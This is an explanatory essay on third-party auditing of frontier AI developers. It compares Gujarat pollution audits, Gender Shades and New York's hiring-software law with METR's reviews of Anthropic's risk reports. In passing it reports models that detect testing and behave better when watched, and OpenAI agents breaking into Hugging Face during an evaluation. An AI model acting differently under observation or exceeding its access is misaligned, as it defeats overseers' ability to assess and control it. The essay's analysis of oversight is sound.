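An auditor from outside the company can still depend on it. Internal reviewers work for the company itself, as OpenAI's safety team did when it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, with the launch party already planned. A hired auditor belongs to another organisation, but the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. Someone else appoints and pays an independent auditor, and the company can't stop it from publishing. Most outside examiners of frontier developers fall somewhere between hired and independent.

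Third-party audits may examine a model or the company behind it. Even if an audit of GPT-4o alone had found nothing dangerous, an audit of OpenAI's practices would have found a launch plan that didn't wait for the test results, which is a bad sign for later models too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to an audit of practices. The non-profit evaluator assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies, rather than testing one model before its release.

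### How an audit makes a claim worth paying for

Suppose, using invented numbers, that businesses will pay 100 for a model they know is safe and 60 for one they think was made carelessly. Making a model safe costs its developer 30. Any developer can say it is careful, so buyers ignore the claim and pay everyone the same. A developer that spent the 30 would not get a higher price, so no developer spends it, and every model sells for 60.

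If we add an auditor who charges 5 and never makes a mistake, a careful developer passes, sells for 100 and keeps 65 after paying for the safety work and the audit. That is more than 60, so responsibility now pays, even though the safety work costs the same as before.

A careless developer can also apply and hope. If the auditor passes a share f of careless applicants, such a developer expects

60 + 40f − 5,

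which is more than 65 once f is above 25%. An auditor who passes more than a quarter of careless developers therefore makes carelessness the better business plan. Buyers may take a long time to notice. The volunteers in the label experiments trusted a labelled system more without knowing how well anyone had checked it.

The example also assumes that buyers care about what the auditor tests. They would probably not pay an extra 40 for safeguards that protect only strangers. An audit of those safeguards would have to be aimed at someone else, such as a regulator that can punish the developer or an insurer that can charge it higher premiums.

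### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

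Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants said they paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile factory. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, they changed the rules:

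- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors weren't expecting it. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that passed but still looked plausible. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range.

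The table covers all the pollutants and uses the study's estimates. The last row is a rough calculation because pollution varies from one visit to the next.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of passing readings | 29 points | 5 points |
| Violations that auditors reported as passes | about 65% | about 14% |

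The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from more honest firms taking over the work.

The last row also shows how an audit can give false assurance. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are careless and all 100 apply for a certificate. An auditor who passes every careful company and 65% of the careless ones certifies 50 careful companies and about 33 careless ones, so 40% of the certified companies are careless. Choosing a certified company lowers a buyer's risk of getting a careless one only from 50% to 40%, but a buyer who trusts the certificate may stop making its own checks. If the auditor passes only 14% of the careless companies, about 12% of the certified companies are careless.

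Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Around six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely statistically significant.

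The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest audits led only the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties, to cut their pollution. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its electricity cut off, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

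Duflo and colleagues changed all the rules at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped on its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over time plants or auditors might learn to bribe the engineers. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

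### The companies that *Gender Shades* named

Nobody commissioned the best-known audit of AI products, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It published each company's error rates, which were highest for women with darker skin.

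Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women in the first audit | In August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the audit all released new versions within about seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, could have read the audit and tested their own software, but their error rates were still above 20%. Public embarrassment seems to have prompted improvements mainly at the companies the audit named.

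Five companies are too few to be sure that being named in the audit led to the improvements, and the named companies weren't chosen at random. Microsoft and IBM may have been planning better versions anyway, or they could have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. They also had a commercial reason to fix the errors, since a company that sells face analysis earns more if the software works on everyone. A company might respond very differently if an auditor told it to stop selling the software to police.

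These auditors needed no permission, because anyone could buy access to the products. That doesn't work for a model that a developer hasn't released.

### New York City's missing audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires an employer that uses AI software to screen job applicants to have an outside auditor test the software for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped build the software or own a stake in the company, but the employer or the software's seller still chooses and pays the auditor.

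The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and go on using the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and only 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the software.

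The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software. The law also applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. An employer with a low ratio has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. Each day counts as a separate violation, so the fines could grow if the law is enforced.

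The State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city was doing little to find violations. The city department responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. This audit was much like the rechecks in Gujarat, except that it checked the regulator's work.

The department relied heavily on complaints and had received two in two years. A rejected applicant often can't tell that software made the decision, let alone that an audit is missing.

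### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic mostly reviews its own risks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts write regular reports on the danger from its models, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether each report is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude of one of its risk assessments.

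Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report meets two conditions. First, the report must cover a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version must omit so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. The trust can request a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

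In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

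Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The review is therefore less reassuring than its headline, that an outside evaluator agrees the risk is low. An engineer might call a weak bridge safe because no lorries use it yet, but that isn't approval of the bridge. METR's main reason for agreeing likewise becomes weaker with each more capable model. The review came out on 20 October, about 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic had released new models in between.

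For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, described its own work as relatively lightweight, and had accepted that Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither and asked only for small changes. The review's harsh wording suggests that METR didn't soften its conclusions to avoid a veto. Still, if other companies can veto reviews, the public can't know how many bad ones they have blocked.

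METR had far more information for a second review, published on 5 November. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

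Anthropic removed many of the details behind that estimate. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could have shown rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible and lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR did have the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on what Anthropic removed.

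Outside review has had at least one modest effect on what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected a revised version. A better report is useful, but it doesn't by itself change a model. All three reviews covered models that Anthropic was already using, so they came too late to affect the decision to use them.

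METR has examined OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), it reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

### Donations, tokens and the company's good side

METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates and depends on donations, according to Scripps News. But the companies do give it the model access and free tokens (the units developers charge by) that it needs to do its work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to "stay on their good side" because companies grant access voluntarily.

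An evaluator that criticises a developer may lose the chance to evaluate it. For an organisation that exists to do evaluations, that could matter even more than the fee a hired auditor may lose by criticising a client. Donations may create a different pressure, because donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results, although METR's agreement that risk was low suggests that it doesn't simply give them what they want.

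| Audit | Who chose the auditor? | Who paid? | Could the subject stop or edit the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Not formally, but it could hire someone more lenient |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | No |
| Face analysis | The auditors chose themselves | Not the companies | No |
| New York City | The employer or the software's seller | The employer or the seller | It could decide that the law didn't apply |
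| METR's October review | Anthropic agreed to it | METR's donors | Anthropic could veto or redact it |

Anthropic's policy includes sensible conflict-of-interest rules for full outside reviews. A reviewing organisation can't own a stake in the company, and the people involved can't be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. These rules would exclude many hired auditors. Anthropic still draws up the list of candidates, though the trust has to approve its choice.

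In October 2026 the company loosened its control over publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant power over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then described three levels of access:

- Reviewers at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.
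- Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, and they can object to these in public.
- Those at the highest level have similar publishing rights and nearly the same access as employees.

METR is at the highest level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customers' data or the design of the models. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the lowest. Some control over what SecureBio publishes makes sense, since a careless report could help someone build a weapon. But these weapons mostly threaten people who aren't Anthropic's customers, and a reviewer that needs Anthropic's permission to publish can do little for them.

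### Too little time and no agreed test

Even an honest evaluator needs enough time with a model. Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. One evaluation company wanted to test whether models could find serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, it would have had to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

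Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Gujarat's auditors had a similar problem, because plant operators knew the date of each visit and could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The engineers' surprise visits helped, but a surprise test of a model works only if the model can't distinguish it from ordinary use.

A test just before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the public could use them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests. If so, outside evaluators need to be present during development and to examine a company's practices at least as closely as the finished model.

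The deeper problem is the lack of an agreed standard for what counts as a safe result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is ahead of the science. Developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the test.

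In Gujarat, the limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and another engineer could repeat the measurement a week later. An auditor of a frontier developer can check some facts almost as firmly, such as whether a promised test took place or whether monitoring covered every training run. But the auditor's assessment of the overall risk of catastrophe is an expert opinion, and readers need to see the evidence behind it. Heavy redaction therefore makes an audit report much less useful.

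### Four layers and no penalties

Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Gan's model suggests that the accord's audits would reduce the danger without slowing the race. According to Gan, the companies accepted four layers of controls and audits but face no penalties. A company that fails an audit or breaks the accord would suffer mainly in reputation. Reputation can matter, as the face-analysis companies showed, but those companies could fix their fault in months and then had a better product to sell.

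Audits could do much more if someone had to act on the results. Gan takes the model's inputs from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project imagines outside assessors who estimate each company's risk and a government that caps it. Its forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at about 40% under that system and 75% without it. Those figures are guesses, but the reasoning matches what happened in Gujarat, where the worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

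Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a standards body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. It still has power over them because brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. Company money is therefore less of a problem when companies can't choose another supervisor. A voluntary AI body would lack that protection, since a developer that disliked a result could leave.

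Elon Musk proposed that developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to do this and would be keen to find faults. But they might also exaggerate those faults, or test leniently in the hope of being treated the same way. Developers that fear leaking information to METR are unlikely to let a competitor's engineers test their models.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to accept outside evaluators inside the company. That would remove some of the pressure on evaluators to please developers, because developers could no longer refuse to have them, though they might still be able to choose lenient ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies without other measures, including common standards, a way to report failures to outsiders and a duty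 to fix them. Otherwise, Bogen warned, audits may become a "checkbox exercise".

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. To avoid the problem seen in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, a state could assign the auditors, charge developers a standard fee and pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the checks. To deter an auditor who would gain $100,000 in future business from a lenient report, the loss if a recheck exposed it would then have to exceed $500,000.

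Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms competed for the work each year. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and AI appears to be such a case, judging by METR's 11 weeks of data.

A yearly audit would also be too slow to protect people from each new model. Anthropic recently earned most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a company could release a model and replace it between two audits. A yearly audit is better suited to checking things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a launch and whether the company's monitoring works.
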